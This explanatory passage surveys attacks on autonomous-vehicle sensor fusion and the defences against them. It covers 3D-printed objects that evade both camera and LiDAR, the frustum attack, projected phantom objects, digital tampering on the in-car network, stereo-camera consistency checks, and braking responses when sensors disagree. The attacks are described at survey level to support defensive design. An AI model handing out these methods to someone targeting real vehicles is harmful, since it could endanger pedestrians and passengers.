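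With radar as a third sensor, a car could brake when any two sensors detect a pedestrian. If radar also missed 1% of pedestrians and the sensors failed independently, the car would miss about 0.03%. An attacker would have to fool two sensors to add or hide a pedestrian. But real sensors do not fail independently, since heavy rain can impair cameras and LiDAR at once. None of these rules helps with the colour of a traffic light, which only the cameras can detect.

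Instead of a simple rule of this kind, many perception systems use a neural network that learns how much weight to give each sensor, and the weight may differ between tasks. In their survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat an attack on one sensor as continuing through the software only if its error dominates the combined result. MVXNet barely reacted when Shahriar and colleagues delayed its camera data, so it would probably also ignore many false pictures. That would protect it from attacks on the camera, but it would also make the camera of little use for exposing false LiDAR data.

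### Attacks that fool both sensors

Comparing camera and LiDAR data reveals no conflict if both sensors make the same mistake, and an attacker can cause this with a single object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues used an optimisation program to find a shape that makes an object hard for both sensors to detect. They then 3D-printed the object, which an attacker would only have to place on the road.

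The LiDAR still receives reflections from such an object, even though its detector does not recognise it. Checking for any unexplained group of points in the car's path might therefore reveal the object when comparing the detectors' outputs does not.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton and colleagues at Duke University describe the frustum attack, named after the widening region of space that lies behind a box drawn in the camera picture. The attacker does not alter the picture, but adds false LiDAR points in line with a real car at another distance. The false points still match the picture, because a point 20 metres ahead and one metre to the right appears at the same pixel as a point 40 metres ahead and two metres to the right. The fusion software may therefore place the car at the false distance.

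*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes a theoretical attack that would make both the camera and LiDAR detect an object that isn't there. An infrared projector would add a pattern to the camera picture while a second device added matching LiDAR points. The attacker would have to estimate how the two sensors are aligned and synchronise the signals to within tens of milliseconds.

Adding LiDAR points from outside the car is difficult. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that attackers can create only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, that newer LiDARs have countermeasures, and that false objects closer than five metres remain hard to produce. But a false object further away may be enough if the software predicts that it will cross the car's path.

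| Attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' printed object | Physical: a place on the road |
| Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack | Physical: a line of sight to the LiDAR |
| *Cross-Modal Phantom* | Physical: a line of sight to both sensors, with precise timing |
| Equal delay of camera and LiDAR, as in DejaVu | Digital: the in-car network or the sensors' computers |
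| Matching edits to the picture and the LiDAR data | Digital: both data streams, or the computer that receives them |

A second sensor gives less protection against digital attackers if both sensors send their data to the same computer. Someone who controls that computer can erase a pedestrian from both the camera picture and the LiDAR data. An attacker with a device on one camera cable cannot alter the LiDAR data, so LiDAR is most useful against attackers with limited access.

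### What can a car with only cameras compare?

A car without LiDAR or radar can still compare cameras that show the same area. An object appears in a different place in each picture, and the shift reveals its distance:

shift = f × B / Z

Here B is the distance between two cameras that point in the same direction. If they are one metre apart and the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead shifts by 50 pixels between the two pictures, and one 40 metres ahead shifts by 25. An attacker who alters only one picture creates an object that the other camera does not show. If the attacker alters both but uses the wrong shift, the object's apparent distance will not fit its size or its position on the road.

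How much of the road this protects depends on where the camera views overlap. An attacker who controls the computer that receives all the pictures could also calculate the right shift for each picture. Zeng and colleagues' editor matches inserted objects across six cameras, but far too slowly for live video.

Wheel sensors and gyroscopes can help detect a frozen or replayed view, and a map can help detect a sign in the wrong place. None of these can reveal a pedestrian whom an attacker has erased from every camera view that would show them. A car with LiDAR would still have a separate measurement of that person, which is the strongest security argument against relying on cameras alone. The argument holds only if the LiDAR data takes a different route from the camera data and the software acts on it.

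### What should the car do when its sensors disagree?

A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one, and so can authentication if one data stream passes its check and the other does not. The car often has to act before the disagreement is resolved.

PhyScout responds to an alarm by telling the control software to ignore the suspicious action. If the car is braking hard for a phantom pedestrian, this can prevent a rear-end collision. But if the alarm is false and the pedestrian is real, it cancels the braking needed to avoid hitting them. Quinonez and colleagues left the response to future work. Neither team tested which response leads to fewer crashes.

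When sensors disagree, the car's response should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If the LiDAR detects a solid object in the lane but the camera shows an empty road, the car should brake, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than hitting a person. If only the camera shows a pedestrian, the right response depends on how far away the pedestrian appears to be.

Suppose the pedestrian appears 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car could slow gently, by 2 metres per second squared, while it collects more evidence. After two seconds, it would still be 21 metres from the pedestrian and would need only 8 metres to stop by braking hard. A camera running at 20 frames a second would have captured another 40 frames by then. If the pedestrian first appears at 20 metres, the car has almost no time to check and has to brake.

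An attacker can therefore still make the car stop by showing it something sudden and close, which would be enough for a thief like the one Peri and Wool describe. Once the LiDAR has confirmed that the road is clear, though, the car could move slowly away from where the attacker wants it, warn its driver or remote operator, and choose a stopping place further away.

A robotaxi could not go far without relying on its cameras. LiDAR and radar might keep it from hitting anything, but it could not read the next traffic light. To cross the junction, it would need a trustworthy spare camera, a reliable radio signal from the light or help from a remote operator. A camera-only car has even fewer options, since it would have to determine which of its cameras were reliable. In a car with a human driver, a clear warning may be the best response, because the driver can look through the windscreen. But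 at 50 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react will travel 35 metres first, so the car still has to start slowing down by itself.
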